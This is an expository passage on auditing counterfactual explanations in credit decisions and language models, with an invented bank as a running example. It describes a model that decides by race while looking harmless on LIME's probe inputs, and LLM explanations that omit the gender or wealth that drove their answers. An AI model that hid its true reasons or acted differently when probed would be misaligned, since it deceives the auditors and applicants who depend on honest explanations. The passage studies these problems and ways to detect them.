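Cryptography can limit the provider's freedom to manipulate explanations. In *ExpProof* (2025), the provider publicly commits to one set of weights and one procedure for computing explanations, without revealing anything about the weights. Each explanation comes with a proof that the provider followed that procedure with that model. If the proof also covers the applicant's real record, the provider can't secretly change her age by half a year.

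This would stop the favouritism but not the misleading distances. A network tuned like those of Slack and colleagues would pass, because the standard search does return the distant counterfactual, and every applicant would get one. An attack on importance scores that the workshop paper also describes would pass too. In that attack, the model used only race to decide about people in the COMPAS records, but behaved harmlessly whenever an input looked like one of the artificial cases that LIME generates. LIME ranked a harmless feature highest every time. A provider could commit to such a model as easily as to any other. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still counts this kind of manipulation among the most significant findings in its field, though its examples mostly concern importance scores.

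Recipients could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, proves that this can take an enormous number of queries, especially when there are many features. His results concern explanations that describe how a model behaves around a case. One query is enough to check that a counterfactual is valid, but whether it is the nearest also depends on the model's decision for every closer input. The networks of Slack and colleagues misled people about whether their counterfactuals were the nearest.

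## Counterfactuals that language models give for their own decisions

The misleading counterfactuals in the last section were at least valid, because a search had run the model on them. That check is missing when a language model both makes the decision and writes the explanation. Suppose the invented bank gives a language model the refused applicant's letter, and the model refuses her. She asks what would have made a difference, and it answers that she would have got the loan with an income of £50,000. This is the same sentence as before, but the model generated it as a plausible reply to her question, and nobody has run the model on a letter with that income.

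The input is now text instead of four numbers. Distance functions for tables are already disputed, but they start from a fixed list of features. A letter can change in its facts, wording, order or tone, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the size of such a change. Some use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. By this measure, raising the applicant's income from £40,000 to £90,000 is a change of one character, while lowering it by £1 to £39,999 is a change of five.

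### How to test a self-written counterfactual

The usual test has four steps:

1. The model gets a case and decides it.
2. The tester asks the model for the smallest change to the case that would reverse its decision.
3. The tester gives the changed case to the same model in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation.
4. The tester compares the new decision with the one that the change was supposed to produce.

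The counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other decision in step 3, and a model's validity is the share of its counterfactuals that are valid. A valid counterfactual is minimal if no other valid one is closer to the original input.

Checking a counterfactual in a fresh session makes a large difference, as Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found with seven open models in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* In one task, the models read a description of a person from census data and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000. In a fresh session, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer for 67% of its own counterfactuals, compared with 99% when the earlier conversation was still in view. For Mistral Small 24B, the figures were 53% and 99%. So if an applicant asks the bank's chatbot to confirm what it has just told her, a yes may be very weak evidence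 that it was right.

Validity was lowest in mathematics. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a fresh session the model answered 26. Most of the seven models had validity below 10% on such problems. The test is harsh because the model must both find a problem that fits a given answer and predict its own reply.

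### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

Testing whether a counterfactual is minimal requires knowing the nearest valid one, and nobody can run a model on every possible letter. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using small sets of possible inputs. In their income task, a person has only an age from 17 to 96 and one of 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 possible people. They described each person in words and recorded the model's decision, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay. They did the same with 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients, with four features each.

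The distance function, Gower's distance, divides each change by the feature's range and averages the results over the features. In the income task, making someone eight years older is a distance of about 0.05, the average of 8/79 (about 0.10) for age and 0 for education. The excess distance is how much further the model's counterfactual is from the original input than the nearest valid one. It can't exceed 1, the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

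The researchers tested seven models in two ways. They first asked simply for a counterfactual, and then, separately, for the smallest change that would reverse the decision:

| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Validity on the income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly the nearest counterfactual, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
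| Excess distance of OpenAI's o3 on income, houses, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the models were not asked for a small change, they gave counterfactuals far past the boundary. For houses that o3 had put below $1.5 million, it often answered with the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This is like telling the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £1 million and no debt. That is true, but she learns almost nothing from it about why the bank refused her.

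When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. This is like the bank telling the applicant that £42,000 would have been enough, when she would be refused again if she relied on it. The small excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, which came mostly from cases already near the boundary.

Mayne and colleagues tested two less worrying explanations for the models' failures. The first was that the models' decisions were unstable, but when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording. The second was that the models couldn't compute the distance, but o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials and was still no better at finding counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal.

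The most likely cause is that the models weren't predicting their own decisions. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict what it would decide. The model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own decisions step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would do in another session.

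Companies have since replaced all seven models, so these figures are not evidence about the latest ones. The three tasks were also much simpler than a real loan application, which made them an easy test in that respect.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) also tested older models, this time on free text. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters, judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures for decisions about people, Llama 3.3 70B reached 90% and 67% where Llama 3.1 8B reached 33% and 6%, although they write that their smaller models tended to do better. Increasing size may stop helping fairly early, since Mayne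 and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and good counterfactuals in the 2025 income test, where all the models of publicly known size had at least 27 billion parameters.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared ways of asking for these explanations. In one, the model first had to name the words that mattered for its decision and then change only those. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but fewer of them reversed the decision. A provider could therefore make the explanations look better but less accurate by changing how it asks for them. Wording also affects other reports that models make about themselves. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of framing shifted what models reported about their own state, although that state stayed the same.

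### Stated reasons and measured reasons

A valid counterfactual can still leave out the reason that matters most, as when the invented bank never mentions postcodes. A tester can look for such omissions by comparing the reasons a language model gives with the measured effect of each fact on its answers. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

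Their method turns this into two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' gender. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The tester collects 50 answers to each version. The measured effect is the average, over the changed versions, of

Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

where P(y) is the share of trials in which the model gives answer y to the original question and P′(y) is the share for the changed one. The sum is 0 if the answers stay the same. In the nursing example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The stated effect is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender was 0%. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts, so 1 would mean that explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

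On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking of these models, all now obsolete, is not reliable.

The broadest test of newer models comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They didn't ask models to write counterfactuals. Instead, they asked whether a model's ordinary explanation helps someone predict its decision on a similar case. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the second decision, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the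 explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped, but even the best left predictors with about two-thirds of their errors.

Explanations written by other companies' models that had given the same answer were almost as useful as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. For Claude 4.5, the figures were 30.2% and 28.0%. The researchers emphasise the difference, which was positive for all five families and suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could also have given. The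 predictors in this study were models, whereas *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included human participants, who worked with explanations from the older GPT-4.

### Whether the errors flatter the model

On the bias questions of Matton and colleagues, the explanations of the two GPT models regularly cited people's behavior and left out their identity, regardless of the measured effect of each. This suggests that errors in such explanations tend to hide embarrassing reasons. If the errors were random, an applicant would be as likely to be given an embarrassing reason that didn't matter as to miss one that did.

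One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which of them was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that nobody could tell, and the GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help with measuring. So the mention of wealth had made them cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations left it out. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one, and its explanations still didn't mention wealth.

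Other omissions don't obviously make the model look better. One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest measured effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

The 2026 test found little sign that newer models give explanations that make them look good. Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. This was true of 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations, 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 7.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's. In the income task, a change in education raised the risk of a highly misleading explanation by roughly half, and a change in occupation raised it by about a quarter. Changes in race, sex or age made practically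 no difference. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant facts, and are not hiding prejudice.

This is only partly reassuring. If a model hardly uses race in a task, leaving race out of the explanation can't mislead anyone, so the result might reflect the model's decisions more than its candour. Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active intervention. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

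Models don't always explain their decisions in a flattering way. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which text a teenager had written, then were told the correct answer and asked to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that described its bias most fluently also made the judgments most affected by it. A self-critical explanation may therefore sound honest without being more accurate.

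The errors are systematic, but they do not always make the model look better. Depending on how the tester asks, counterfactuals change the input more than necessary or too little to change the decision. Explanations favour the reasons people usually give, which are often respectable. When the real reason is not respectable, the effect is the same as if the model had hidden it.

### What training improves

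Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, several groups have tried rewarding it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. For example, a model says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful. If "secretly" is inserted into the story, the answer might change to taking credit, and the explanation should then mention that word. They rewarded two models with eight billion parameters for mentioning an insertion exactly when it had changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset not used in training.

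Models trained only to predict which insertions would change their answers learned to do this well, but still failed to mention those insertions in their explanations. Identifying what affected a decision and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size. The training also transferred poorly between inserted random words and inserted statements of the user's opinion.

Larger models show a similar limit. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They trained models of up to 235 billion parameters to write reasoning from which a second model, the monitor, could predict the answer without the hint. The monitor's detection of the hints' influence improved by 35 points on a score that combines hits and false alarms, but its predictions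 on ordinary variations of the questions improved by only 2 points. The gain in detection didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. An applicant's question about her income is closer to the ordinary variations than to the planted hints.

Training can also make an explanation true by changing the decisions. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model until its descriptions of which requests it refuses agreed with its behaviour. When they changed the descriptions, another model's success in predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they changed the behaviour, the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The invented bank could likewise change its model's behaviour, training it to approve the applicant's letter at £50,000 to match its explanation. This would help her get the loan next time but would not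 help her contest the refusal, because the earlier model may have refused her for a different reason.

It is also unclear what a trained model has learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. The weights the models reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then recalls without observing how it decides. The source of a correct report may not matter to its recipient, but a stored fact could be wrong after the model changes or in an unusual case.

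None of these experiments trained a model to state the smallest change that would reverse its decision, so the conflict between validity and minimality may remain.

### Explaining a whole course of action

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, each of which can affect what it sees next. If the bank's agent requests documents, checks a credit file and then refuses a loan, a tester can't just change one line of the input and compare the two answers. A different income might lead the agent to request other documents, and chance events along the way might differ too.

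Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study this problem for agents that control a wireless network. After seeing the outcome of an instruction, a user wants to know what would have happened with a different one. Running the agent again with the new instruction mixes the effect of the new wording with new chance events. Their method models the user, agent and network as a causal system, infers from the first run which chance events are likely to have occurred, and generates several possible outcomes for the new instruction. After calibration on earlier cases, it returns a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen high probability. It did much better than running the agent again.

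The agent doesn't write these counterfactuals, and they describe what would have happened under a different instruction, not why the agent acted as it did. The tests of self-written counterfactuals described above all concern single answers, mostly choices between two options, so they give little indication of whether an agent could correctly say which fact from ten steps earlier would have changed its action if it had been different.

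## Checking a counterfactual before relying on it

Anyone who can submit inputs to a model and read its decisions can test a counterfactual explanation instead of trusting it. This could be an auditor, an official who oversees the system, or an applicant whom the provider allows to ask questions. Suppose an auditor checks what the invented bank told the refused applicant, that she would have got the loan with an income of £50,000. The bank claims that this is her nearest counterfactual. It measures distance by dividing each change by the median absolute deviation and adding up the results, and it never changes the postcode. The auditor sees decisions but not scores:

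| Check | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Submits her record with an income of £50,000 | Approved |
| Nearness | Looks for a smaller change that leads to approval | Finds none |
| Stability | Lowers her recorded income by £100 and repeats the bank's search | Still £50,000 |
| Forbidden features | Submits her real record with a favoured postcode | Approved |
| Sampling | Changes only the postcode in 59 other refusals | 95% chance of an approval, if postcode alone could reverse 5% of refusals |

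The explanation passes the first three checks. An auditor who stopped there would not learn that a favoured postcode would also have been enough.

### Running the changed input

An auditor can check a counterfactual with two queries. The auditor should first submit the applicant's unchanged record. If the model approves it, the bank may have used a different record, changed the model since, or let an employee overrule the model. The auditor should then submit the record with the changes the explanation describes. If the model refuses that one, the explanation is false for the model being tested.

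If the model approves the counterfactual application, the counterfactual is valid for that model now. The approval doesn't show whether the counterfactual is the nearest one, which others the bank could have given, or whether the model the auditor tested is the one that refused the applicant. An applicant who wants recourse also needs the counterfactual to stay valid when the bank updates its model, which *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* treats as a separate property.

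### Searching for a nearer counterfactual

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, suggest a simple way to test whether a counterfactual is the nearest one. The auditor draws random inputs that are closer to the person's record than the reported counterfactual. If the model's decision for one of them differs from its decision for the person, that input becomes the new candidate, and the auditor draws again from the smaller region.

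Suppose the bank had told the applicant that her nearest counterfactual was a debt of £2,000, at a distance of 2.0. If the auditor draws random changes to income, years and debt within that distance, the model approves about 10% of them. Twenty draws therefore have an 88% chance of including at least one approval, which would show that the claim is false. If the bank had instead named an income of £50,000, at a distance of 1.0, the auditor would find no closer approval, because no smaller change to these three features adds ten points.

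Random draws work badly when a model has many features, because almost all the draws land far from the person's record. The share of draws that land within half the reported counterfactual's distance from the record falls from one in eight with three features to about one in a million with 20. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail, and that for some kinds of model it is computationally hard to check whether a counterfactual is the nearest one.

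*ExpProof* describes another search that needs only queries. It picks random directions and moves away from the record in small steps along each one until the decision changes, then keeps the closest input where the decision changed. In the experiments, it used at most five directions and 250 steps in each, or 1,250 queries per person. It can miss the nearest counterfactual, which may lie in a direction it didn't try. An auditor who can see the whole model can use hill climbing from several starting points, or an exact solver such as MACE if the model is small enough.

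If the auditor finds a nearer counterfactual, the explanation is still true, but the bank was wrong to call it the nearest, and the applicant may have been told to change more than necessary. There may be an innocent reason, such as a search that stopped early. The auditor should use the bank's own distance function and frozen features before suspecting that the bank tuned the model to mislead.

If the auditor finds no nearer counterfactual, this proves that none exists only if the search was exact, and only for that distance function. The applicant's income counterfactual passes partly because the bank held the postcode fixed and chose a distance function that favours changes to income.

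### Altering the input slightly

Slack and colleagues showed that a hill-climbing search can return very different counterfactuals for two almost identical records. An auditor can check for this by altering a record slightly and running the provider's search again. The distance to the nearest counterfactual can't change by more than the size of the alteration, so if the distance to the returned counterfactual changes by more than that, the search missed the nearest one for at least one version of the record.

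In the earlier loan-term example, shortening the requested term by one month cut the distance to the reported counterfactual from 40 months to 1, so the first search must have missed a nearer counterfactual. A jump in the advice alone would not show this, because even the true nearest counterfactual can switch from a shorter term to a longer one while the distance stays the same.

A stable result is weak evidence that the search is reliable. A dishonest provider knows which alteration its model responds to, but the auditor has to guess. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that, if nothing is known about the model, its decision on one nearby input gives no information about its decision on another. A neural network can approximate any function, including one whose output changes in small regions anywhere. They conclude that only an approximate check is possible, such as testing a random batch and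 hoping it is representative, because an auditor usually can't try every nearby input.

An applicant who plans to follow the advice should also test inputs close to the counterfactual. Virgolin and Fracaros do this by specifying, for each feature, the largest rise and fall that bad luck could reasonably cause. They treat the features a person is advised to change separately from those she should keep the same. If the refused applicant reaches an income of £50,000 but her debt has grown by £1,000, her score is 43 and the bank refuses her again. If her debt could grow by as much as £5,000, she should aim for an income of £55,000.

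### Changing the forbidden features

The auditor should change each feature that the provider has no right to use, and leave the rest of the record as it is. If the model then approves the applicant, she has evidence for a complaint, even if other counterfactuals are much nearer to the original record. Changing the refused applicant's postcode to a favoured one raises the score to 44, and a single query is enough to show this. The earlier searches couldn't find this counterfactual because the bank had frozen the postcode.

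Testing features one at a time can miss a dependence on several of them together. Huang and Grote describe a candidate whom a model would accept only if she were both white and a man. This can happen even in a model that only adds up points. Suppose the model gives six points for being white and six for being a man, and she is ten short. Either change alone leaves her four points short, but both together take her past the threshold.

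Testing every combination of changes to k yes-or-no features takes 2^k − 1 queries, so ten features take 1,023. Features with more values take more queries. For example, five categories of race, two of sex and ten age bands make 99 changed versions of one record. An auditor with a limited number of queries could test only single features and pairs, which takes 55 queries for ten yes-or-no features, but would miss a case where three have to change together. Testing every combination may still be worthwhile when no single change reverses the decision, because, as Cheon and colleagues point out, either nothing can reverse it or several features have to change together.

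A model may also use a forbidden feature that doesn't change the decision in a given case. Suppose another applicant earns £36,000, has been in her job for three years and owes £12,000, for a score of 30. A favoured postcode would raise her score to 40 and reduce the extra income she needs from £14,000 to £4,000, but the bank would still refuse her. An auditor who saw only that the decision stayed the same might wrongly conclude that postcodes don't matter.

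The counterfactual helps the auditor avoid this mistake. The bank would approve her at £50,000 and refuse her at £49,000, so the auditor sets her income to £49,000 and then changes the postcode. This time the model approves her. The auditor can also start from £50,000 and check whether changing any feature leads to a refusal. In a model that adds up points, these two starting points are enough to detect any feature worth at least a point. In a more complicated model, a feature may matter at one income and not at another, so the auditor has to repeat the test from other starting points.

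Even a model that passes all these tests may discriminate through other features. Huang and Grote give the example of ZIP codes, which can stand in for race in segregated areas. If an auditor changes a person's race but not her address, the model's decision may stay the same. The invented bank doesn't record race, so an auditor has to test changes to the postcode and find out separately who lives in the favoured postcodes.

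Huang and Grote also distinguish one person's complaint from a claim about a group. A reversed decision can support her complaint without showing that the model discriminates against everyone like her. A model with similar results across groups may still have wronged her. To find out how common the problem is, an auditor has to test other people's refusals.

### Sampling refusals

Suppose that changing the postcode alone would reverse a share s of all refusals. If the auditor picks n refusals at random and changes the postcode in each, the chance of finding at least one reversal is

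1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 5%, then 59 refusals give a chance of 95.2%, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is 0.048. Rarer reversals require larger samples:

| Share of refusals that postcode alone would reverse | Refusals needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of refusals needed is roughly three divided by the share. Testing one yes-or-no feature takes one query per refusal. With three such features, testing all seven combinations on 59 refusals takes 413 queries.

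If changing only the postcode reverses even one refusal, the model depends on postcodes for at least one person. If the auditor tests 59 refusals and finds no reversals, they can be 95% confident only that changing the postcode alone would reverse no more than about 5% of all refusals. At a bank that has refused 10,000 people, that could still be almost 500. The calculation also assumes that the auditor picked the refusals at random. A bank that supplies the sample could choose people whom a favoured postcode wouldn't have helped.

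The auditor can save queries by sampling where reversals are most likely. The invented bank's postcode points can only reverse a refusal if the applicant is at most ten points short. The auditor can recognise these applicants because the bank told them that an income increase of £10,000 or less would have been enough. If 70% of them live outside the favoured postcodes, testing three of their refusals gives a 97% chance of finding at least one reversal. However, a sample chosen this way doesn't show how common reversals are among all refusals.

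### How many queries an audit needs

Yadav and colleagues studied more generally how much explanations can help an auditor. They call a model sensitive to a feature if at least two inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions. They measure sensitivity as the share of all pairs differing only in that feature that get different decisions. They require an auditor to detect a sensitivity above some threshold ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and never to report sensitivity when there is none. They require nothing when the sensitivity is above zero but no more than ε.

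Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs, and the number needed is of the order of

(1/ε) × log(1/δ)

Using the natural logarithm and setting both ε and δ to 5% gives 60, almost the same as the 59 refusals above. The number doesn't depend on the type of model.

Yadav and colleagues prove that one query for a counterfactual explanation is enough to show which features a linear model uses, provided that the explanation is the true nearest counterfactual under Euclidean distance. The shortest way to a flat decision boundary is at a right angle to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight, and a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero.

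For the refused applicant, with income and debt in thousands of pounds and the postcode treated as a number between 0 and 1, this counterfactual is £94 more income, 0.19 more years in the job, £94 less debt and a postcode of 0.94. The applicant can't act on it, because a real postcode is either favoured or not. But the four changes are in the ratio of the model's weights, 1 to 2 to −1 to 10, so the auditor can see that the model uses postcodes. From the bank's real explanation, the auditor can learn only that income matters, because the bank froze the postcode and used a distance function that favours changing a single feature. The theorem shows what an auditor could learn if they chose the rule for generating the explanation, but a provider who chooses the rule can prevent this.

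Other kinds of explanation help less in the worst case. Anchors describe a region in which the decision stays the same, and a provider can truthfully choose regions that give the auditor no new information. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that a case takes through the tree as the explanation. In the worst case the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has branching points and end points, but their experiments needed far fewer. These are three of their results, averaged over 1,000 runs:

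| Data and feature tested | Size of tree | Queries with path explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The auditor in these experiments stops as soon as a path includes the feature. But a tree can branch on a feature and still give the same decision on both sides, so the auditor should also check that changing the feature reverses a decision.

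All of these reductions in queries depend on the provider being truthful. If it might lie, the auditor has to check each explanation, which can take more queries than the explanation saves. For anchors, Yadav and colleagues conclude that random testing is the better choice when the provider is likely to lie. For a counterfactual, the auditor can check validity with one query, but the one-query audit works only if the counterfactual is the nearest one, which is harder to check.

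### Proving that the same model answered

Every check so far depends on the auditor querying the same model that decides about applicants. Yadav and colleagues write that an auditor can't detect when a provider uses an entirely different model for all its answers and explanations. They suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

An auditor who has letters that the bank sent to applicants, and the records behind them, can catch a careless substitution by checking whether the bank's answers match the letters. If a substitute model disagrees with the real one in 5% of cases, checking 59 randomly chosen letters gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. But the bank could store its old decisions, repeat them when asked, and use the substitute only for new inputs, which include counterfactuals.

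Cryptographic proofs like those described earlier could close this gap, because they show that an answer came from the model the provider committed to. The bank would have to publish its commitment before it decides about the applicant. Otherwise, it could commit to a substitute model.

*ExpProof* provides a proof for LIME explanations, not counterfactuals. The proof covers the model's predictions on 300 inputs sampled around the person's record and the calculation of the explanation from those predictions. The provider and the customer each contribute a random number that determines the sample, so the provider can't resample until it gets an explanation it likes. The same technique could stop a provider from rerunning a noisy counterfactual search until it gets the answer it wants.

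In the experiments, the networks had two layers of 16 units and the random forests had five or six trees. For the networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The version that first walks outward to find an input with the other decision took 4.85 minutes to prove. This suggests that proving a simple counterfactual search is practical for models of this size. Proving only that a counterfactual is valid should take much less computation, since the proof would need only the model's decisions on the original input and the changed one.

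These proofs don't rule out a model that the provider trained to give misleading explanations, as *ExpProof* acknowledges. Ruling that out would require a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The provider proves that the hidden model came from a stated training procedure and a dataset it has committed to, so it can't have secretly added a term that rewards misleading counterfactuals. The provider could still have poisoned the dataset. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZkAudit, a broader system for proving facts about a hidden model's training and data, and lists counterfactual analysis among the audits it supports.

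The technique is not yet practical for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that generating proofs still takes a long time, and that existing systems make one proof for the whole model, which limits how large a model can fit in a graphics processor's memory. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs as a product, and that for the largest models the extra computation is orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. A bank with a small credit model could use the technique much sooner than one that uses a large language model to read application letters.

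### Without access to the model

Most refused applicants can't submit inputs to the model, which limits what they can check. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives them another reason. They prove that a person who receives one explanation from a remote service can't verify it. The provider can always invent a second model that ignores the forbidden feature but gives this person the same decision, and then explain that model instead. The explanation will fit everything she knows. Contradictions appear only over many requests, and Le Merrer and Trédan found that someone looking for them would be unlikely to spot one in practice.

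Groups of applicants who pool their explanations may not do much better at checking them, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed for explanations that describe the region around a case. The researchers recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its full specification or training data. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model. The explanations could still mislead people in other ways.

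A counterfactual names one exact input, so it is easier to compare with other people's decisions than a description of a region is. If the bank refuses someone who earns £50,000, has been three years in the job, owes £12,000 and lives outside the favoured postcodes, it has contradicted what it told the first applicant, unless it has changed its model since. Exact matches are rare when a model has more than a few features. An applicant can make these comparisons more useful by asking the bank which features it used and which ones it kept fixed in its search, since she can't compare herself with others on a feature she doesn't know about.

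Le Merrer and Trédan also describe the traditional test for a discriminating bouncer, in which an association sends several people who differ only in the feature it suspects. Two testers could apply to the invented bank, each with three years in the job and £12,000 of debt, one from a favoured postcode and one from elsewhere. They should have incomes at which the postcode could make a difference. At £45,000 the bank approves the first with 49 points and refuses the second with 39, while at £30,000 it refuses both. The association can use the £50,000 in the applicant's explanation as a guide and choose incomes just below it.
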